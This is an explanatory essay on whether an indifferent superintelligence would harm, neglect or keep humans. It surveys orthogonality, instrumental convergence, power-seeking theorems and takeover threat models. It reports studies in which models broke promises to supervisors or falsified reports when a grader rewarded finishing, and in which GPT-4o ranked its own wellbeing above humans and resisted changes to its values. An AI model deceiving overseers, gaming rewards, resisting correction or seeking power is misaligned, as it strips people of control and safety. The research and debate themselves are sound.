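# Would a Superintelligence Be Indifferent to Humans, and Would It Extend Our Lives Only to Keep Us Stable?

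## What it means for a superintelligence to be indifferent

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain that matters. AI risk researchers have argued for about twenty years over how such a system would treat humans, and the best-known answer is that it would have no attitude to them at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that there is reason to worry because people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The sentence is in his chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), on page 333. Yudkowsky announced a draft of the chapter in an email of 4 June 2006, *Two draft papers*, and draft copies have the wording that people usually quote, "does not hate you, nor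 does it love you".

In the chapter, the line describes an AI that has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and so has the power to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky argues that the rearrangement kills everyone unless the AI chooses it with regard for what happens to living things. The line therefore combines the idea that the AI gives people no weight with the idea that it has both the power to take their atoms and a use for them. The first can be true without the second, since an AI that gives people no weight might have no use for their atoms, or might have a better use for the people themselves.

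### Goals, intelligence and means

Yudkowsky's chapter describes one way to picture superintelligence, as a mind that thinks as people do but a million times faster, completing a year of thought every 31 seconds. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses the term only for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military ones.

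A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. In an example from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), most people have no passion for tax returns but file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do care about. Wanting, in this sense, need not involve feeling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a procedure can rank actions, and favour those that keep it running or bring it resources, without ambition or resentment.

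The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine what the ends are. An evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build, and some philosophers reject even the claim about possibility.

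Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and survival. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare this with driving: *Instrumental Convergence* notes that drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. A sand-counter that placed no value on its own survival would still have a reason to avoid a shutdown, because a machine that is off counts no sand. (There are theorems to this effect about idealised agents, and a dispute over how far they carry over to trained systems.)

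### Indifference as a weight of zero

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that follows one picks the action with the highest expected number. A very simple utility function is enough to separate the attitudes an AI might have to people:

U = V + wH

Suppose an AI's utility is U = wH + V, where H is human welfare, w is the weight human welfare carries among the AI's final goals, and V is everything else it wants. A hostile AI has w below zero, so it counts harm to people as a gain in itself. A caring AI has w above zero. An indifferent AI has w equal to zero, which leaves U = V.

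Indifference in this sense differs from misalignment, which means pursuing goals that go against what the developers intended. If a developer wants a machine that only counts sand and gets one, the machine is indifferent but not misaligned.

The formula is a simplification. Trained systems may not maximise anything, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that training a system with rewards does not establish that it pursues reward once it is in use. A single H also doesn't specify whose welfare it measures, and an AI could care about the shareholders of the company that built it while giving everyone else a weight of zero. The formula is still useful because it shows that setting w to zero does not settle how the AI treats people, since H can still affect V. Informal talk about uncaring machines tends to miss this.

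Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and let V be the number of digits it produces in a year, in trillions. Human technicians run the plant that powers its computers. When they fall ill, the plant has outages and V is 80. Medical care for them uses resources that could have added 5 to V, but it prevents the outages, so V rises to 95. The AI therefore provides the care, even though w is zero. Some years later, robots run the plant. Robots don't fall ill, so V is now 100 without the medical care and 95 with it, and the AI stops the care. If new solar panels on the site of the technicians' town would add another 10, the AI clears the town, with the same attitude to the technicians as when it provided their care.

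Now suppose that the care also raises the technicians' welfare, H, by 20. A caring AI keeps providing the care after the robots arrive if 20w is more than 5, that is, if w is above 0.25. But a mildly hostile AI also provides it in the early years. With w at −0.5, treating the technicians scores 95 minus 10, or 85, while leaving them ill scores 80. So while people are useful, good treatment is weak evidence that an AI cares about them.

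### What an indifferent AI might do with people

A superintelligence that gives humans zero weight could treat them in at least five ways. One, described in Yudkowsky's sentence, is to cause their deaths as a side effect. The AI takes land, energy and matter for its own uses, and people die without them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This was the standard worst case for a long time. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) observed that earlier work had mostly gone no further than extinction by an AI indifferent to human survival.

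An indifferent AI could also kill people on purpose. Humans can switch machines off, and humans who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might compete with the first for resources or destroy it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats a potential rival as an especially urgent threat, because the AI does not control when one might appear and might have to act early. The AI would be killing people to end a threat rather than out of hostility, so it would accept any other method that was as quick and reliable and used no more resources.

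A third possibility is that the AI would neglect people, leaving them to live with whatever it had no use for. That could be most of what they have now or very little.

If people have something the AI wants, it might trade with them. Optimists sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from exchange even when one of them is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts the math but denies that it protects anyone, since the same principle did not keep horses out of glue factories once cars arrived. The principle only compares trading with not trading, so it does not cover the case where one party can take what the other has.

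Finally, an AI might keep people manageable, meaning unlikely to disrupt what it is doing. This could involve food, entertainment, medicine and long life, but also sedation or confinement. People's behaviour affects V here, and their welfare matters only insofar as it changes that behaviour. A weight of zero therefore sets no minimum for the quality of people's lives. Sotala and Gloor argue that survival could be worse than extinction if most people suffered for most of their lives. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future for good, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity".

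Fiction writers imagined machines keeping humans long before anyone analyzed the idea with utility functions. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells where a machine meets every need, and they die when it breaks down. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) follow an order to guard men from harm so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence for humanity's good. Williamson's and Asimov's machines are closer to care than to indifference, so a machine that keeps humans need not be indifferent to them.

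### Ignorance and slight care

An indifferent AI can still know what people want. A superintelligence would presumably understand human wishes better than people do, and it would have good instrumental reasons to study them, since it would benefit from predicting the behavior of anyone who might switch it off. That knowledge improves its estimate of how people will affect V but does not change w. Conversely, an AI with w above zero and false beliefs about what makes people's lives go well could do a great deal of damage while trying to help them. More intelligence would help correct those beliefs, but it would not raise a weight of zero.

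An AI that cares only slightly about people is harder to classify. In the pi example, once robots run the plant, a w of 0.001 makes the technicians' medical care worth 0.02 to the AI. The AI would have to give up 5 to provide it, so the technicians do exactly as badly as under an indifferent AI. If it had to give up only 0.01, they would get the care. How much a tiny positive weight helps people therefore depends on how much the AI must give up to treat them decently.

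Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption behind this calculation. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they imagine an AI that has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it. They argue that having partly humanlike values is different from having the full set of human values at a low weight, and that the AI's other preferences would distort this one. The AI might preserve people only after editing them to suit itself, much as humans who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.

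In the formula, such an AI has w at zero and a term inside V for something that only resembles human welfare. This seems right as a point about definitions, and learning more about people would not make the AI care about them, because it would not be making a mistake by its own standards. How often training would produce an AI that values the resemblance instead of actual human welfare is a separate, empirical question. The examples do not answer it, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says explicitly that they are not predictions.

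### Indifference by default and instrumental benefits

The common picture of an uncaring superintelligence contains two claims that need separate support.

One claim is that a superintelligence would be indifferent by default. "Default" here means what developers would get with present methods if they did not first learn how to give an AI the goals they want. MIRI goes further and, in its briefing, calls human extinction the default consequence of superintelligence. It has elsewhere reported that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That estimate depends on more than indifference, because the AI would also have to gain enough power to kill everyone and have more reason to do so than to neglect people, trade with them or keep them. Someone could therefore accept indifference by default and still think extinction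 much less likely than MIRI does.

The other claim is that any good an indifferent superintelligence did for people would be an instrumental benefit, meaning one it provides because doing so serves its other goals. This mostly follows from the definition, since an AI with w at zero has no reason to do anything for people unless doing so raises V. The exception is an unintended benefit, as when an AI designs a better battery for its own purposes and people get hold of the design.

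We cannot tell from the definition alone which benefits to humans would raise V. Anyone who holds that an indifferent AI would extend human lives to keep people stable has to show that longer-lived people would be more productive or less disruptive, by enough to justify the resources spent on extending their lives. They also have to show that the AI could not get the same result with fewer resources.

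## Whether an AI's goals would include human welfare

The argument that a superintelligence would be indifferent by default has three premises:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Very few possible goals give any weight to human welfare.
3. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and many different goals lead to that behaviour. Training therefore does not settle what a system ends up wanting.

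If all of this is true, developers who cannot choose an AI's goals directly should expect goals that don't include human welfare. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a superintelligence with bad goals is possible. How training shapes goals matters more for predicting which goals an AI will have, and researchers can partly test this on existing models.

### Moral truth as a source of good goals

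Some philosophers think that enough intelligence would bring good goals with it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reviews the main arguments for this view and rejects them. In one, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reason that a system better than people at every other kind of thinking should also be better at moral thinking, and so could work out that making paperclips is not a worthwhile use of the universe. Peter Railton's argument is more empirical and draws partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, so a system that became generally intelligent would normally pick up moral abilities on the way.

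Dung replies that these arguments are about what an agent can work out, so they don't address the orthogonality thesis, which is about what an agent wants. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It might also be able to revise its goals but have no motive to, because an AI that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them.

A stronger argument, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, concludes that a superintelligence would not only know what morality requires but also be motivated to do it. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a good enough thinker can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). *Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it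 will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. Realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism, although Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. Strict internalists would say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, but classifying it this way wouldn't make it less dangerous. *Against Coercion* has a related weakness, since it assumes that the AI is a genuine moral agent, and whether training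 would produce one is the point in dispute.

Bostrom similarly allows for moral realism. He argues that even if fully understanding the moral facts would motivate anyone to act on them, an agent could be superb at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

Dung's reply about motives relies on the idea that agents tend to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies this, arguing that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail at anything it is still trying to do. Bostrom himself lists exceptions. For example, an AI might change its goals to make its promises credible to others, or because it already wants to become more compassionate. But an AI that is free to change its goals still needs a reason to change them in favour of people, and the timing argument does not give one.

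The orthogonality thesis therefore holds up well as a claim about what is possible. It is a weaker objection to Railton, whose hypothesis is about what usually happens when a mind learns. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but finding them is the step that Dung is willing to grant. A moral superintelligence also might not favour humans. Dung concedes in a footnote that it might cause our extinction if extinction were morally good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, nevertheless see signs of an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI systems will also be more moral, and cite the orthogonality thesis against it.

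### Agents with many competing values

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a different argument against the orthogonality thesis. He says that intelligence cannot work without values, because an agent in the real world has far too many possible actions to examine. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible lines of play.

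According to Heylighen, animals cope because evolution has given them many separate evaluations, such as pain, bitter tastes, fear and a sense of fairness, that direct their attention to what matters. They never add these up into a single score. The evaluations often conflict, and each keeps the others from going to extremes. Language models have learned a similar mixture from human writing. If a user asked one to design a system to maximise paperclip production, it would not propose feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

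The point about search shows only that an AI cannot check every possibility. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> lines of play. They need a learned sense of which moves look promising, so Heylighen is right that intelligence depends on some kind of evaluation. But a chess program evaluates moves by how much they help it win, which is its single goal. An AI could likewise be very good at judging what is relevant to its goals without any concern for people.

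Heylighen also doubts that any AI could pursue an instrumental goal like removing obstacles, because the possible obstacles are endless. His examples include hurricanes, termites, meteorites and nesting birds. But an AI would not have to deal with every obstacle to act against the few people able to switch it off.

His description of current models is more persuasive than his argument about all possible ones. If models do pick up a mixture of values from human writing, the mixture probably includes some concern for people, and the single-minded paperclip maker is a poor guide to what developers are building. But this doesn't show that the concern would carry much weight. In the formula from the previous section, U = V + wH, V can contain a hundred competing values while w, the weight on human welfare, is zero.

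### Why counting possible goals says little

In 2012 Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That claim was reasonable when researchers expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now begin by training models on enormous amounts of human text, which is nothing like picking a goal at random from all possible goals.

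One of Heylighen's own calculations shows how badly counting possibilities can mislead. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers of 500 words, and almost all of them are gibberish. From these numbers alone, we would expect a language model to produce gibberish. Models write readable answers because training selects a tiny fraction of the possible ones. There is also no neutral way to count goals, because the proportions depend on how we divide them. We could divide "make paperclips" into a million goals, one for each size of paperclip, or divide "help people" just as finely.

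Bostrom foresaw that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Training a model on text is a much looser way of passing on human motives. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the value profiles of language models with those of people and finds that the models cluster at one edge of the human range. The distance from closed-source models to the human average is 87% greater than the typical distance between two people, and for open-source models it is 43% greater. The human type closest to the models scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. So the models' values are not typical of humans, though they are clearly not random.

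### What training leaves open

The counting argument still has some force where more than one goal would fit the training. Dung in effect treats the reward that developers specify as the trained system's final goal. But researchers have found systems that scored well while tracking something else. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was on the right during training. A program for spotting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

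An AI assistant that treats people well in training could value their welfare, their approval or a high score. These goals produce much the same behaviour as long as developers are watching the assistant and scoring it accurately.

One way to find out what a model values is to make it choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They showed the pairs in both orders and then fitted a score to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of a model preferring x to y is

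P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model answered at random or went round in circles, no set of scores would predict its choices. In fact the scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled.

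The team then used the scores to calculate exchange rates. By these rates, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Outcomes that would give an AI coercive power tended to score low with larger models, but so did changes to the models' own values.

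GPT-4o's choices look like those of an agent that gives people positive but very unequal weights. These findings are troubling, but they aren't evidence of indifference, because a model that gave no weight to people would have no reason to prefer a Japanese life to an American one. Different models' scores also became more alike as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, models are acquiring many of these values from their training text without developers having chosen them.

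It is less clear that the preferences affect what models do outside the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, with fitted scores that predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports for a supposed competition. Each model was told that if its piece won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged the pieces without seeing this promise.

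The models' own ranking of outcomes didn't affect how well they wrote. Judges preferred the piece a model wrote for the outcome it favoured 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The prompt could still change the quality of the writing. When the researchers urged a model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse.

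The test was narrow, since it used an imaginary sponsor and one piece of writing, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Still, a superintelligence that spared people because it cared about them would need preferences that guide its long plans even when other goals conflict with them. Coherent choices between pairs of options do not establish that a model has such preferences.

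The answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. An earlier study reported that an OpenAI reasoning model was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o about trolley problems (whether to sacrifice one person to save several). *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the prompt to remove several sources of bias, and GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the options and ran checks on their method, which helps, but their exchange rates still come from one kind of question.

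In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models' motives more directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished at any cost. A model that tries to do what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases, while one that seeks a high score should follow the grader.

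In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work. The version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. In tests on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

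This is good evidence for the premise that training can reward the right behaviour without producing the goal behind it. A model whose goal is a high score will treat people well if it predicts that the grader will reward this, but human welfare could still have no weight among its final goals. In that case, it would have no reason to keep treating people well once no grader was scoring it.

This evidence is limited because the trend comes from a single training run, the tasks were short, and the models that companies release have been through safety training. Højmark and colleagues cannot tell whether a model pursues the score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and they tested honesty rather than concern for human welfare. They expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. Tests on present models cannot show what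 goals a far more capable system would have after it had examined them and gained the ability to change them.

### How far slight care would go

Soares thinks that training an AI on human text is unlikely to be an easy way to give it even a small concern for people. Developers would have to make the AI care about people's actual welfare and not some substitute, and the concern would have to survive as the AI reflected on its values. He considers that almost as hard as full alignment, because a developer who could do it would already have solved most of the problem. He also gives little weight to the friendliness of current models as evidence of concern, because a system can predict what a caring person would say without caring.

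Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, think it is fairly natural for an AI to be slightly kind to humans. Greenblatt puts the chance at about half. Humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings, and a model that learns from humans might do so too, even if its developers made no serious effort to make it kind beyond what was commercially useful. Critics answer that humans are only one example. Our kindness probably owes a lot to ancestors who had to live with the same few people for years, and AI training has little like that. This objection seems fair for minds in general but weaker for language models, which learn from human writing.

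Even if an AI does care slightly, it might not spend anything on people. Say that it devotes a share s of its resources to them and the rest to its other goals, and that ε is the small weight it gives them. If every unit of resources spent on people is worth as much to it as the last, then

U = εs + (1 − s)

and the best choice is s = 0 for any ε below 1. People get nothing, however cheap they are as a fraction of the total, because the same resources always do more for the AI's other goals. The result changes if the first resources spent on people matter most and later ones matter less and less:

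U = ε ln s + (1 − s)

The best choice is now s = ε, so an AI that gives human welfare a weight of one millionth would give people a millionth of its resources, which could be a large amount.

Greenblatt has something like the second case in mind. By slight caring, he means being willing to make small sacrifices in the decisions that come up, however many resources the AI gains. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics think this pattern is natural for humans but a poor guide to systems trained by reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues report one mildly encouraging result, that a logarithmic curve often fits how models value different numbers of lives. But those models were choosing between written descriptions and gave up nothing by choosing people.

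An AI whose choices are partly random may also fail to stick to the same choice throughout a long plan. Suppose it picks "leave the Earth alone" 10% of the time when asked for a quick decision. If a real plan required it to make that choice separately at each of ten steps, it would do so at every step only about once in ten billion attempts. An AI that could commit itself at the start would avoid this problem, so the worry applies mainly to systems whose care is only a tendency to give a certain answer.

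An AI might value something resembling human welfare and still alter people to suit itself, as the previous section described. Small preferences could lead to many such outcomes. An AI that began as a personal assistant might want a world full of people with rewarding tasks for it to do, and another might want the Earth to be as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible. If a small preference is enough to make an AI save people, it is also enough to make an AI alter them or their world. Greenblatt accepts that such motives could exist but replies that an AI could remake the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources.

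An AI that values some feature of people can get more of that feature by changing or replacing them, whereas one that respects what existing people want has a reason to leave them as they are, because they can object. Soares's critics find this sort of respect plausible because human writing is full of it, but no experiment has yet shown that a model has learned to act on it when it isn't being evaluated.

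## Why an indifferent superintelligence might still kill people, and what sparing them would cost

Soares has argued that an AI that gives people no weight would kill them, even though it would have no reason to harm them as an end in itself. Some steps of his argument work only if the AI hardly cares about people, but another would apply even if it cared about them a good deal.

### Soares's argument

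The argument starts with the chemical energy in plants and animals. An AI that burned them could think faster, design machines sooner or launch its space probes earlier. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies are always slipping out of reach, so an earlier launch would let the probes reach a few more of them. Although the biosphere holds very little energy compared with the Sun, Soares argues that the AI could harvest both, and that the biosphere would be worth harvesting if it held more energy than it took to collect.

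*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that an average square metre of land holds around 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy and receives around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day. Burning all living things would therefore yield a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of sunlight. That energy is worth having if it takes almost no resources to get, but the gain is small.

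The AI could also kill everyone without touching the biosphere. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, or took the Sun apart, the Earth would freeze. It could leave a gap in the collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth, which catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but an AI with no interest in people has no reason to give up even that much.

A superintelligence might also kill people to stop them from building a rival, as described earlier. Soares thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owns against whatever they might build next. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that an AI would prefer plans that are fast, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century, and that leave few decisions to anyone else. A group of AIs that had agreed to share the universe would also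 have reason to stop people from building another superintelligence, since a newcomer would reduce every member's share.

But the AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them, by guarding them or taking away their computers. One critic of Soares points out that several AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own bodies.

Finally, Soares argues that being useful to an AI might not keep people alive. Humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, and laboratory-grown meat may change that. A capable enough AI could take a useful human apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms. Horses did not die out when cars replaced them, but Soares thinks they survive because some people enjoy having them around.

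Under the formula U = V + wH, an AI takes something from people when the gain in V, its other goals, is larger than w times the loss in H, human welfare. Burning the biosphere and blocking the Sun bring it very small gains relative to everything else it could have, so it would do these things only if w were zero or extremely close to it. Replacing people also requires that the AI have no attachment to existing people, although it might value something that resembles them. A rival superintelligence could take a large share of everything the AI hopes to get, and even an AI that cared moderately about people might kill them to prevent that if it had no gentler method. This step requires only a conflict over resources in which people can affect who wins.

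### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the part about resources into mathematics. They divide a model universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate score for each region's final state:

U = U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>n</sub>

The agent is indifferent to a region if the region adds the same amount to its total score whatever happens there. Let u be the best score it can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. Suppose the agent can extract resources from the region and eventually recover whatever it used to do so, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them. If those resources would let it score more than u elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes something from the region, because a strategy that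 takes nothing scores at most u elsewhere and the region adds the same amount either way.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about what happens in the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by Δ, it still takes some of the region's resources whenever they would let it get more than u + Δ elsewhere.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions. People live in one, which reads 0110, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent cares about the other, which reads 0000. If it leaves the human region alone, it can burn two of its own bits to switch the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can switch all four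 of its own. Because this gains it two more 1s, even an agent that cared about the human region would take at least something from it if the region's state mattered less to it than those two 1s.

An agent that cares more about the human region still turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, regardless of how the inhabitants wanted them arranged.

The theorem is weaker than the conclusion that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Taking "something" from a region could mean stripping it bare or removing one rock. In the bit universe, the agent takes everything only because each extra bit is useful and the agent loses nothing by burning it. The model agent also knows the consequences of all its actions and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model cannot show when a more limited system would start to behave this way. Their argument does answer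 the objection that people would be safe because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. To show that an indifferent AI would leave people alone, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents with different goals would have in common. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can.

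A small example shows the idea. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run can end up in one of three states, where it will stay for ever. One is Off, in which its operators have shut it down. If it avoids Off, it can choose between A and B. Nobody knows how the agent values these states, so we can assign them the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Off | A | B | Best end state |
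|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |

Staying on is best in four of the six orders because there are two ways of staying on and only one way of being off. With 99 ways of staying on, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. However rewards are assigned to states, at least as many ways of reshuffling them favour avoiding a particular end state as favour settling in it. They apply this to Pac-Man, where one turn leads straight to a ghost and the end of the game, while other routes lead to thousands of possible end states. Most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

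They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards if its reward function is R. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot affect. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent in Off has power 1/2, the average of one reward. An agent that can still choose between A and B has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

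*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that pursue different outcomes when someone changes their settings.

These theorems are about keeping options open, and they do not show that doing so harms people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense takes power from anyone else.

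### Objections to the theorems

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict about its choices. If it has only two options, we could predict nothing, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In larger decisions and longer plans, it is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or allow it more choices later. For example, suppose ten prizes will come up one after another and the agent can take only one. If it is equally likely to want any of them most, it will turn down the first prize nine times out of ten.

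But an agent biased towards having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it lives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Killing everyone might also leave an AI with fewer choices to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Even a real bias may not make an outcome likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

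Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they might fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources.

The milk example works because the goal is small and soon achieved, but an AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use more resources. Random desires are also a poor model of a trained system, for the reasons in the previous section, and this weakens Gallow's predictions as well as the theorems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by making no assumption about which goals are likely and treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to it whatever its goals are.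 This gives the direction of the AI's incentive but leaves its size open.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on how much power an AI would seek. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So an argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Showing that power is useful to most agents, or even that most agents would seek some of it, is not enough. His main objection is that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

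One of his objections to Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people could not stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

He also shows that the same counting method can give a harmless result. In the three-state example, he replaces Off with a hundred connected states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. One of these states now has the highest reward in 100 out of every 102 orders, so developers could apparently make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the original count faces the same objection, because it also depended on how we divided the possible outcomes into states.

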